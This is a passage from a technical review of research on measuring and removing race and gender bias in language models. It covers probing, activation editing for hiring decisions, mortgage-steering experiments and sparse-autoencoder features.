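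A linear attacker might still succeed after the projection. The direction v is the average difference between female and male vectors multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix, so it generally doesn't point along that difference. Removing v can leave the two groups with different means, which is enough for a linear attacker to predict gender better than chance. Nonlinear attackers are stronger, and Akbari and colleagues' attackers recovered race and gender from fine-tuned BERT's vectors even after earlier erasure methods had edited them.

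The single direction also affects how to interpret the correlation between encoded and expressed bias. Earlier studies had found weak or inconsistent links between the two, which Bouchouchi and colleagues attribute to mismatched prompts and datasets. But many of those studies tested whether models with more encoded bias also behave worse, while the new correlation compares only 14 professions within one model. Both findings can be true. If fine-tuning shrinks every profession's expressed bias by 80% and leaves the vectors unchanged, the correlation within the model stays perfect, even though encoded bias no longer indicates how biased the outputs are.

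### Earlier evidence: debiased models from which bias is easier to extract

Researchers had noticed a gap between outputs and vectors several years earlier. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied shortcuts in training data, not social bias. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Models often answer "yes" when all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, because that answer is usually right in the training data.

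To discourage this, some methods first train a weak model that learns mainly the shortcut. They then give less weight to examples where the weak model assigns a high probability to the correct answer, so the main model learns mostly from cases where the shortcut fails. In one version, the weight is (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the weak model assigns to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.49.

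Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a linear probe could detect the shortcut in the main model's vectors. They trained the probe on a growing part of the data and counted the bits needed to encode the next batch of labels, given the probe's predictions. With two equally common labels, guessing takes one bit per label. Compression is the number of bits needed with guessing divided by the number needed with the probe, so a value of 4 means that the probe needs a quarter of the bits. Unlike accuracy, compression is also higher when the probe can learn the attribute from few examples.

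In one version of the shortcut, the second sentence is a continuous piece of the first. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 6.5% accuracy on examples designed to defeat this version, with a compression of 3.2. The best method raised accuracy to 57.6% and compression to 4.7. Increasing γ within one method also made the shortcut easier to extract. Better behaviour went with higher compression in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, although each comparison covered only six to eight models.

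One plausible explanation is that a model has to detect a shortcut in order to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov note that it isn't necessarily harmful for this information to be easier to extract, since information about negation or shared words can be useful for the task. Their result shows that predictions can become fairer without bias becoming harder to extract from the model's vectors, but not that reducing gender bias always makes gender easier to extract.

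### Superficial debiasing

Orgad and colleagues applied the same measure to gender and found that the effect depends on how the training data is prepared. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from the biographies in Bias in Bios. Oversampling repeats biographies of the less common gender in each occupation, subsampling drops biographies of the more common one, and scrubbing deletes names and gendered words.

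They then tested whether the improvement was in the language model itself or only in the last layer, which predicts occupations from the model's vectors. They froze the fine-tuned language model and retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced data. In the table, expressed bias is the correlation across occupations between the gender gap in true-positive rate and the share of women.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Expressed bias | Expressed bias after retraining the last layer |
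|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling more than halved the correlation but hardly changed how easily a probe could extract gender. Most of the bias returned when the model was given a new last layer. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Developers often reuse a fine-tuned language model for another task with a new last layer, so a model that passed a bias test on the old task may fail on the new one.

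Extractability was a less reliable guide to how biased a model would be. Scrubbing reduced compression the most, yet the correlation stayed at about 0.7 before and after retraining. Across all the occupation models, compression explained 5% of the variation in this correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards. The relationship was much stronger in coreference resolution, where compression explained 82% of the variation in the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. In that task, counterfactual augmentation reduced the accuracy gap from 6.6 to 2.3 points and compression from 1.98 to 1.50, and the gap rose only to 3.7 points after retraining.

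### Does earlier removal survive later fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning leaves gender in the vectors, a developer could try removing it first. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa on the biographies. They projected a gender subspace out of the word embeddings, then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations. Before fine-tuning, the projection reduced the model's tendency to prefer one pronoun for an occupation. After fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

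Even subtracting 50 times the gender component, which reverses and magnifies it, barely changed the pattern of gaps across occupations. The result correlated at 0.96 with the pattern without any edit. A network that started from random weights, with no earlier training on text, developed almost the same pattern after training on the biographies (a correlation of 0.93). The task data alone can therefore produce the gaps, so removing gender beforehand cannot prevent them.

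A regression gave a similar result. A 10% increase in an occupation's share of women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates, while the bias before fine-tuning had almost no effect. But Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies barely changed the gaps in pre-trained RoBERTa, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that subsampling greatly reduced the correlation. The two groups used different measures, and Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, but neither difference clearly explains the disagreement.

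Other experiments with early intervention have had more encouraging results. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that an extra round of bias-reducing fine-tuning could lower bias in models that others later fine-tuned for new tasks. They intervened by fine-tuning the model, whereas Steed and colleagues edited the word embeddings.

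Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, reported that the benefits of reducing bias early carry over to financial decisions. They trained three language models to unlearn links between gender and wealth. The training made the stereotyped answer to questions such as who is wealthy less probable and the opposite answer more probable, and penalised any gap between the two probabilities. For questions about poverty, the gap in Llama-3.1 fell from 0.560 to 0.059.

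They then turned personal records into text, computed embeddings with the frozen model, and trained logistic regression to predict employment, income or credit risk. For Llama-3.1, the table shows the difference between women and men in the share of positive predictions. "Swapped records" means the task data also included a copy of each record with the sex changed.

| Method | Employment | Income | Credit |
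|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.084 | 0.302 | 0.079 |
| Unlearning | 0.071 | 0.299 | 0.073 |
| Swapped records | 0.080 | 0.291 | 0.012 |
| Both | 0.014 | 0.288 | 0.017 |

Unlearning alone helped only a little. The 82% reduction that Arzaghi and colleagues highlight comes from the employment task, where adding unlearning to swapped records cut the difference from 0.080 to 0.014. In the other two tasks, adding it barely reduced the difference or made it slightly larger. When they instead fine-tuned Llama with LoRA to assess credit, the model that had first unlearned the stereotypes had a difference of 0.118, compared with 0.050 for the original. The credit dataset is small, so that increase may be partly noise.

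These results conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than they first appear to. Arzaghi and colleagues froze the language model or added small adapters, so training on the task data could undo less of the earlier change. Their best employment result also required a change to the task data. They measured "intrinsic" bias from answer probabilities rather than by probing the embeddings. The records stated each person's sex, so an attacker could probably still have recovered it from the embeddings.

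### When training does change the vectors

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that the timing of counterfactual augmentation, which adds gender-swapped texts to the training data, matters. In the last layer of BERT-large, gender had a compression of 23.08. Compression was 11.98 in a version trained with gender-swapped texts from the start, and 20.34 in one that received them only after the original training. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised compression slightly when they applied it to the smaller BERT-base after its original training.

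Compression fell by half, but gender remained easy to recover. At a compression of 11.98, the probe needed only about 0.08 bits per label instead of one. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that fine-tuning for occupation prediction, with no attempt to reduce bias, greatly lowered the compression of gender, often below that of an untrained network. They suggest that much of the bias in such classifiers comes from the final layer, which fits what Orgad and colleagues saw when they retrained that layer.

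In *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models* (2026), Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about the vectors. They fine-tuned two versions of BERT-large on recruitment data, after first training one of them on gender-swapped texts. They then compared how similar the vector for an occupation was to the vectors for "male" and "female". Their statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of similarity, so 0 means the distributions are identical. For "HR", D was 0.26 in the ordinary model and 0.13 in the one trained on gender-swapped texts. For "plumber", it was 0.52 and 0.16.

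The changes were smaller between Llama2-7B and its chat version, whose further training included human feedback on safety. When the gender word and the occupation appeared in the same sentence, D fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for stereotypically female jobs and from 0.22 to 0.17 for stereotypically male ones. When they appeared in neighbouring sentences, D fell slightly for stereotypically male jobs but rose from 0.05 to 0.08 for stereotypically female ones. The chat version differs from the base model in many ways unrelated to gender, so bias mitigation may not have caused these changes.

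Similarity between two words is again a narrow measure. In the ordinary BERT model, "plumber" was closer to "female" than to "male", the opposite of the stereotype, so it is doubtful that similarity tracks the bias a recruiter would care about. Nizhnichenkov and colleagues did not train an attacker or test whether shortlisting decisions became fairer.

Fine-tuning can hide an attribute more thoroughly if its objective includes the vectors. Liu and colleagues' adversarial training on hospital summaries did this for the one vector it targeted. Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on preferred answers, so the training did not reward removing gender information that the answers did not reveal.

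## Hiring decisions: editing activations while the model runs

Developers can edit a language model's activations while it runs instead of fine-tuning it, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did when they removed a gender direction from Llama. Hiring is a harder test for this approach because the output is a decision about a person and clues to race and gender can appear anywhere in a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the approach made decisions based on résumés fairer.

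### Paired résumés and realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés of IT workers and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. They varied only the names and pronouns on each résumé, to signal a Black or white man or woman. They measured the gap between two groups as the difference in the share of candidates accepted for interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles.

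With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the gaps reached 12 percentage points averaged over the four instructions, and almost 15 points with a single instruction. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting all phrases about diversity from Meta's culture text made little difference.

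Stricter screening may explain part of the increase. A name can only change a close decision. With the simple prompt, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates. With Meta's text they accepted 40% to 83%, and the two models with rates nearest 50% had the largest gaps. But GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell only from 75% to 59%, while its race gap rose from 1.1 to 6.6 points, so strictness probably isn't the whole explanation.

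Asking for a short explanation before the answer did not solve the problem. With Meta's text, the race gaps in three commercial models were between 0 and 4 points, but adding the top-10% rule produced gaps of 5 to 8 points. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender changed, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For one résumé, it described the candidate's government experience as transferable when the name was Tamika Williams, but as a possible poor fit for a technology company when the name was Todd Baker.

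### Do newer models favour the same groups?

Audits from 2026 mostly found the same direction of bias, but smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points and, in a similar test, men by 1.9. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The prompts gave the firm's name but no culture text, which may be why the gaps were smaller than in Karvonen and Marks.

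Much of this preference seems to come from post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after post-training and found that it made the advantages of women and of Black candidates about five times as large. Across all the post-trained models they tested, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than white ones. In earlier field experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than white ones.

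*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also found that ten recent open models tended to prefer Black and female applicants. But post-training changed the race gap substantially in only two of the models tested, so its effect on race may be less general than Wang and colleagues' average suggests.

The direction of the bias varies. When Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on Singaporean résumés without names, the models favoured those with Chinese and Caucasian markers over those with Malay and Indian ones. When the models scored résumés one at a time, those with male markers ranked above those with female markers in all four ethnic groups. A correction that added points for one group could therefore make some systems more biased. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used treats both groups alike, so an employer doesn't need to know which one the model favours.

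### Shifting activations to a midpoint

The method is called affine concept editing. Karvonen and Marks learned the race and gender directions from a separate, synthetic set of decision scenarios, not from the résumés. For each attribute and each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Average the activations for each group, over all tokens, to get two means, μ₀ and μ₁.
2. Divide each coordinate of μ₁ − μ₀ by the standard deviation of that coordinate, then rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
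3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = u·(μ₀ + μ₁)/2.
4. While the model reads a résumé, replace the activation x of every token with

x' = x − (u·x − b)u.

The model subtracts one such correction for race and another for gender. For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and the group means lie at 8 and 12 along u, then b = 10. For x = (7, 11), u·x = 13, so x' = (7, 11) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.2, 8.6).

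Setting the component to zero, as the gender projections described earlier do, would subtract 13u instead of 3u and give (−0.8, 0.6). At a single layer, both edits remove the same information, because their results differ only by the constant bu. But if the component along u is usually around 10, zero is far outside the range later layers normally receive. The midpoint lies between two typical values, so it should disrupt the model less.

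In preliminary tests, zeroing worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be responsible. Shifting to the midpoint kept these models working, although they still lost more general knowledge than the other models.

### What the edit changed

The table shows the race gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions against discrimination. Positive numbers favour Black candidates.

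| Model | Simple prompt, unedited | Meta text, unedited | Meta text, edited | General Motors text and top-10% rule, unedited | General Motors text and top-10% rule, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 |

After the edit, the average race and gender gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5 in all tests. The largest remaining gender gap was in Mistral, where the advantage for women fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points with Meta's text.

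These averages make the edit look more precise than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. With one instruction, the edited Mistral model favoured white candidates by 3.2 points, and with another it favoured Black candidates by 1.8. In Gemma-3 12B, the gender gap under one instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women after the edit, up from 3.6 before. An employer would use a single instruction, so the results for each one matter. But they are noisy, since 5.4 points is a difference of only 12 acceptances between two groups of 222 applications.

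The loss in performance varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell little except in Gemma-3 12B. The acceptance rates in the table are for Meta's text.

| Model | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, edited | Acceptance rate, unedited | Acceptance rate, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
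| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. The model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards, so the edit also made it more lenient. In Mistral, the gap closed because the model accepted fewer Black candidates. Their rate fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for white candidates stayed close to 33%.

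With the simple prompt, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. But the résumés have no labels showing who deserved an interview, so the experiment cannot show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates. MMLU is only an indirect measure of how useful a model is for hiring.

### Race signalled by a college

Removing names from résumés might not have prevented the race gap. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés, stating that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of similar standing in the same two regions. The table shows the gap in points, which is positive when candidates from the historically Black colleges did better.

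| Model | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 7.6 | −2.1 |

A college can also signal prestige or a style of education, so the unedited gaps alone don't prove that the models responded to race. The effect of the edit is better evidence, because directions taken from scenarios unrelated to these colleges removed most of the gap. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit overcorrected and left a small advantage for candidates from the predominantly white colleges.

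### Is race still recoverable?

Karvonen and Marks aimed to make decisions fairer, not to erase race and gender information. They did not train new classifiers to predict race or gender from the edited activations, so their results do not show how much of that information remained.

Even a linear attacker could probably still recover race or gender, as with the gender projection in Llama, because dividing by the standard deviations generally makes u point in a different direction from the difference between the group means. In the earlier two-coordinate example for LEACE, the standard deviations are 2 and 1 and the group means differ by (2, 1), so dividing gives a direction along (1, 1). After the edit sets the component along that direction to a fixed value, the means still differ by (0.5, −0.5).

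Information that remains in the activations could affect decisions in situations the researchers did not test. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, reused the résumé task with three smaller models. They wrote one set of sentences in which a user claims expertise ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in which a user claims to be a beginner, then used the difference between the two sets' average activations as an "expertise" direction. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the models' internal expertise scores did. Pushing activations towards the novice end reduced the share of candidates that Gemma-2-9B hired from 78.4% to 52.7%, so the direction can influence decisions. This does not show that the demographic differences in expertise scores are large enough to affect hiring without intervention.

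The edit also requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface cannot apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on the four open models. They found that it worked better than instructions in the prompt, their main comparison, but they did not compare it directly with fine-tuning. That would require fine-tuning the same models on the same synthetic scenarios and testing the edited and fine-tuned versions on the résumés.

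### Why an earlier edit transferred poorly

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Nguyen and Tan created fictional job and university applications in which only the name indicated race. Gemma admitted 62% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants to university. This gap is in the opposite direction from those Karvonen and Marks found. Telling Gemma not to discriminate either increased its bias or made it reject nearly everyone.

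Nguyen and Tan searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions that the model uses to represent race. They trained it so that swapping this part of the activation between two applicants would change the decision as if their names had been swapped. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, and swapping that part gave the expected decision up to 85% of the time. They then tried two ways of editing the activation at one layer, on the last token of the prompt. Averaging replaces each applicant's race component with the average over all races, and projection sets it to zero.

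The bias score is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across four racial groups with identical qualifications, averaged over applicants. It ranges from 0 to 50.

| Gemma 2B | Bias score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, unedited | 13.5 | – |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Admissions, projection | 2.6 | +7.6 |
| Hiring, unedited | 8.6 | – |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.3 | +2.3 |
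| Hiring, projection | 0.0 | −64.4 |

Averaging reduced bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Projection reduced bias more in admissions, but in hiring it reached a perfect bias score only because the model rejected everyone. This is further evidence that setting a component to zero can break a model, and it shows why bias scores should be reported with acceptance rates. In LLaMA, averaging reduced bias by 32% in admissions, but the researchers could not reduce it in hiring.

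A subspace learned from admissions reduced Gemma's bias in hiring from 7.3 to 2.7, but the edit's effect also depended on how the prompt was written. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the application stated race explicitly, averaging reduced the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the entire activation with an average did almost as well, so the result is weak evidence that the subspace represented race in particular.

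Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a separate dataset, partly to test whether that would avoid this problem. They also used larger models and changed only one direction per attribute, but at every layer. They computed the directions from group averages instead of training them to reproduce decisions under one prompt template. Any of these differences could explain the better transfer, and neither study tested them separately.

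In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested a different kind of model, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Race directions learned on one prediction task reduced bias on another. This more recent result supports the general idea that such directions transfer, but it does not replicate the résumé experiment.

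### Other clues and other groups

An anonymised résumé can still contain many clues besides the candidate's college. In Tan and colleagues' ablation tests, Gemini 3 Flash could barely identify gender from languages alone, with an F1 score of 0.47. Adding club activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity.

The college test suggests that editing activations could neutralise some of these clues without a list of forbidden words. But Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white candidates, so their race direction may not capture the difference between, for example, Chinese and Malay candidates. They also did not test whether their gender direction would work when hobbies were the only clue.

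The edit also doesn't target age or disability. Bone and colleagues found that post-trained models called back applicants aged 45 or over between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points less often than applicants aged 35 or under. At least nine of the ten models usually rejected the same applicant in 20.1% of cases involving older applicants and 14.5% of cases involving younger ones. In Wang and colleagues' audit, models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without disabilities.

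Correcting race and gender bias could worsen bias based on age or disability. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which tested several methods, including projections at a model's last five layers, warns that reducing one bias can increase others that the method doesn't target. Karvonen and Marks did not measure age or disability gaps before or after their edit, so an employer using it would need to test for them separately.

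## Mortgage decisions: does encoded race matter if outcomes are equal?

Karvonen and Marks edited models whose hiring decisions differed by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a model whose mortgage decisions did not differ by race, and asked whether the race information inside it could still affect those decisions. The paper is a preliminary draft by Bank of England staff and does not represent the Bank's policy.

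### Equal approvals, growing distance

The test used 1,500 pairs of invented US mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and differed only in the name, which came from a list of 15 typically Black or 15 typically white names. Gemma-3-12B, an open model with 48 layers, had to answer A (approve) or B (deny).

The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its confidence was about the same for both groups. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

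Tripathy and Buckmann then compared activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its decision. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the white name from the activation for the Black name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average, μ, grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

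The length of μ alone is a poor measure of how strongly a model encodes race, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer. If every activation tripled in length, the distance between the groups would triple too. The paper therefore also defines a normalised distance, which divides the length of μ by the average length of the two groups' mean activations. In a similar comparison with individual activations, μ was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46. The difference between the groups seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the activations over those layers, so the rise in raw distance is weak evidence that the model amplifies race.

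The drop in the last layer is also hard to interpret. Tripathy and Buckmann see it as a final safeguard that suppresses the difference between the groups. But models like Gemma rescale their activations after the last layer, and a measurement taken after that step would show a drop even if nothing had been suppressed. The two groups' activations also pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than before it, which doesn't suggest that the model removed the difference.

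### Adding the difference back

To find out whether μ can affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model read an application:

x' = x + αμ or x' = x − αμ.

Adding μ to an activation moves it towards the Black group, and subtracting μ moves it towards the white group. The researchers multiplied μ by a strength α of up to 40. For example, if the activation is x = (6, 8) and μ = (0.1, 0), then μ is 1% as long as x, and adding it with α = 40 gives x' = (10, 8). They repeated this at every second layer and counted how many decisions changed.

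In 100 pairs of applicants, the model approved 32 with white names and 31 with Black names. Moving the representations of the 32 approved white applicants towards the Black group at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials at the highest strength. The same edit had little effect in early or late layers.

The effect was strongly asymmetric: moving denied Black applicants towards the white group produced few approvals, and the other two combinations of group and decision also changed little. This may be because the denied applications were further from the approval threshold. The model denied more than two thirds of all applications, many of them with low credit scores. A count of changed decisions doesn't measure whether an edit moved a clear denial closer to approval.

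The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering was most effective on applicants with Black names and worked in later layers. Llama-3.1-8B also had equal approval rates and a growing internal distance between the groups, but steering it often broke the model, which then put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers. All three models therefore combined equal outcomes with a growing internal difference, but the reversals held in only two, and in different directions. If steering simply exposed a stereotype that the models had all learned from similar texts, it would probably have worked in the same direction in both.

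μ was longest in the late layers, but steering there had little effect. The researchers therefore took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. At α = 10, the vector from layer 46 reversed every approval of a white applicant, so late layers still contain a difference that earlier layers can turn into a denial. But that vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so the same α makes a larger change. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the late signal is more relevant to the decision.

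### How good were the controls?

Large edits to a model's activations can disrupt it whatever their direction. When Nguyen and Tan deleted 500 random directions from the activations of Gemma 2B, a much smaller model, it rejected every applicant for both university places and jobs. A steering test therefore needs to rule out the possibility that any large edit would cause denials.

As a placebo, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller, both in raw length and after normalisation, and adding them changed far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that the original vector reflects a consistent difference between the two lists of names, but weaker evidence about what causes the reversals, because adding a shorter vector with the same α is also a smaller change. A stricter placebo would scale the same-race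 vector, or a random one, to the length of μ.

In the experiment's one comparison between edits of equal size, adding μ to the activations of approved white applicants caused more denials than subtracting it from those of approved Black applicants, which caused few. The reversals therefore depend on the vector's direction, not just on the size of the edit.

### Can drive a decision, or does drive it?

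The reversals show that the model's later layers can turn this difference into a denial, but not that it affects ordinary decisions. Adding μ once would move the average white activation to the average Black one, so α = 1 corresponds to the difference that the names normally make. The reversals needed a much larger α. At layer 24, α = 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the activation itself. Swapping the names tests the normal difference directly, and it left approval rates equal.

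Removing information is a better test of whether a model normally uses it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's final activations, then measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information still left word prediction accuracy at about 94%. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 61.9%, while the random control lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT's last step therefore used parts of speech but not phrase boundaries, although a probe could find both.

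Such tests depend on a precise eraser. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that, in two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than INLP did, which makes INLP's results hard to interpret. LEACE and projection along the difference between group means did not have this problem. Tripathy and Buckmann added the race difference but did not remove it. Removing it could show whether race causes the 22 changed decisions or whether any change of name would alter about as many, though it could not narrow a gap in approval rates that is already close to zero.

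### Finding features for race

Some researchers try to edit a model's representation of race more selectively with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and can switch it off by setting its value to zero while the model runs.

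Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that strengthening such features affected model outputs much more than switching them off. In two Gemma-2 models, one feature responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening it raised the share of patients whom the models judged likely to become belligerent by 51 and 80 percentage points. In more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence for a diagnosis in hospital notes, switching off every race feature they had found changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%.

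This supports the objection to the mortgage result, since amplifying a feature can have a large effect even when removing it has almost none. A steering test can therefore overstate how much a model uses race. But race did affect the models' answers in all five of these tasks, and removing the features left that effect unchanged in three of them. The models must have used race information that the features did not capture, so a removal test can understate this use.

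Tripathy and Buckmann had no more success locating race. They searched four layers of their mortgage model with sparse autoencoders and found no features with a racial meaning. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their dictionaries of about 16,000 features were too small.

### Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) gives the best evidence that a model can keep demographic information and still stereotype less. Shan and Mueller asked Gemma-2-9B to match names to a race or gender, which requires demographic knowledge, and to match 41 professions to a race, gender or level of education. An answer such as "janitor – Hispanic" has no factual basis, so a model without stereotypes should spread its answers evenly across the groups.

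They chose up to 100 features per layer to switch off, in two main ways. Attribution selects the features that most affect the probability of the model's answer. Correlation selects the features whose activity most closely follows the demographic label. The stereotype score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers for each profession and a reference distribution, so it is 0 when they match and rises as they differ. The reference is an equal split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. The race and gender features in the table came from the task with names.

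| Features switched off | Name recognition, before and after | Stereotype score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by attribution | 94.9%, 92.9% | 0.910, 0.599 |
| Race, by correlation | 94.9%, 95.2% | 0.910, 1.125 |
| Gender, by attribution | 87.3%, 88.0% | 0.686, 0.644 |
| Gender, by correlation | 87.3%, 87.5% | 0.686, 0.656 |
| Education, by attribution | – | 1.692, 2.969 |
| Education, by correlation | – | 1.692, 1.172 |

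Switching off race features chosen by attribution reduced stereotyping by 34% and lowered name recognition by only two points. The reduction for gender was only 6%. The features that worked best responded to formal or technical language, not to mentions of race or gender. Switching off features that closely followed race increased stereotyping.

For education, attribution made the answers 75% worse. The model began to answer "bachelor's degree" for almost everything. For teachers, it gave that answer 75% of the time before the edit and "master's degree" the other 25%. After the edit, it always answered "bachelor's degree". Shan and Mueller think the edit removed information about particular professions, so the model defaulted to the most common answer.

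The success with race also depended on the prompt format. When the model had to write the group before the word instead of after it, switching off race features increased racial stereotyping and made name recognition worse. Results were better in a separate pronoun test, where accuracy on sentences that contradict gender stereotypes rose from 69.6% to 79.6% with attribution and to 78.6% with correlation.

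These results show that recognition and stereotyping are partly separable in one model, at least for some prompts. The edited model may still be vulnerable to the kind of steering that reversed the mortgage decisions, because it still recognises race from names and so probably retains the information needed for such steering.

### Equal on names, unequal on neighbourhoods

The case for leaving race encoded in a model depends on its decisions being equal, and a test that varies only applicants' names can miss differences. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four open models on 8,373 real applications that US lenders had denied. They showed each application twice, once with the details of its actual neighbourhood and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt included the minority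 share of the neighbourhood's population but not the applicant's race.

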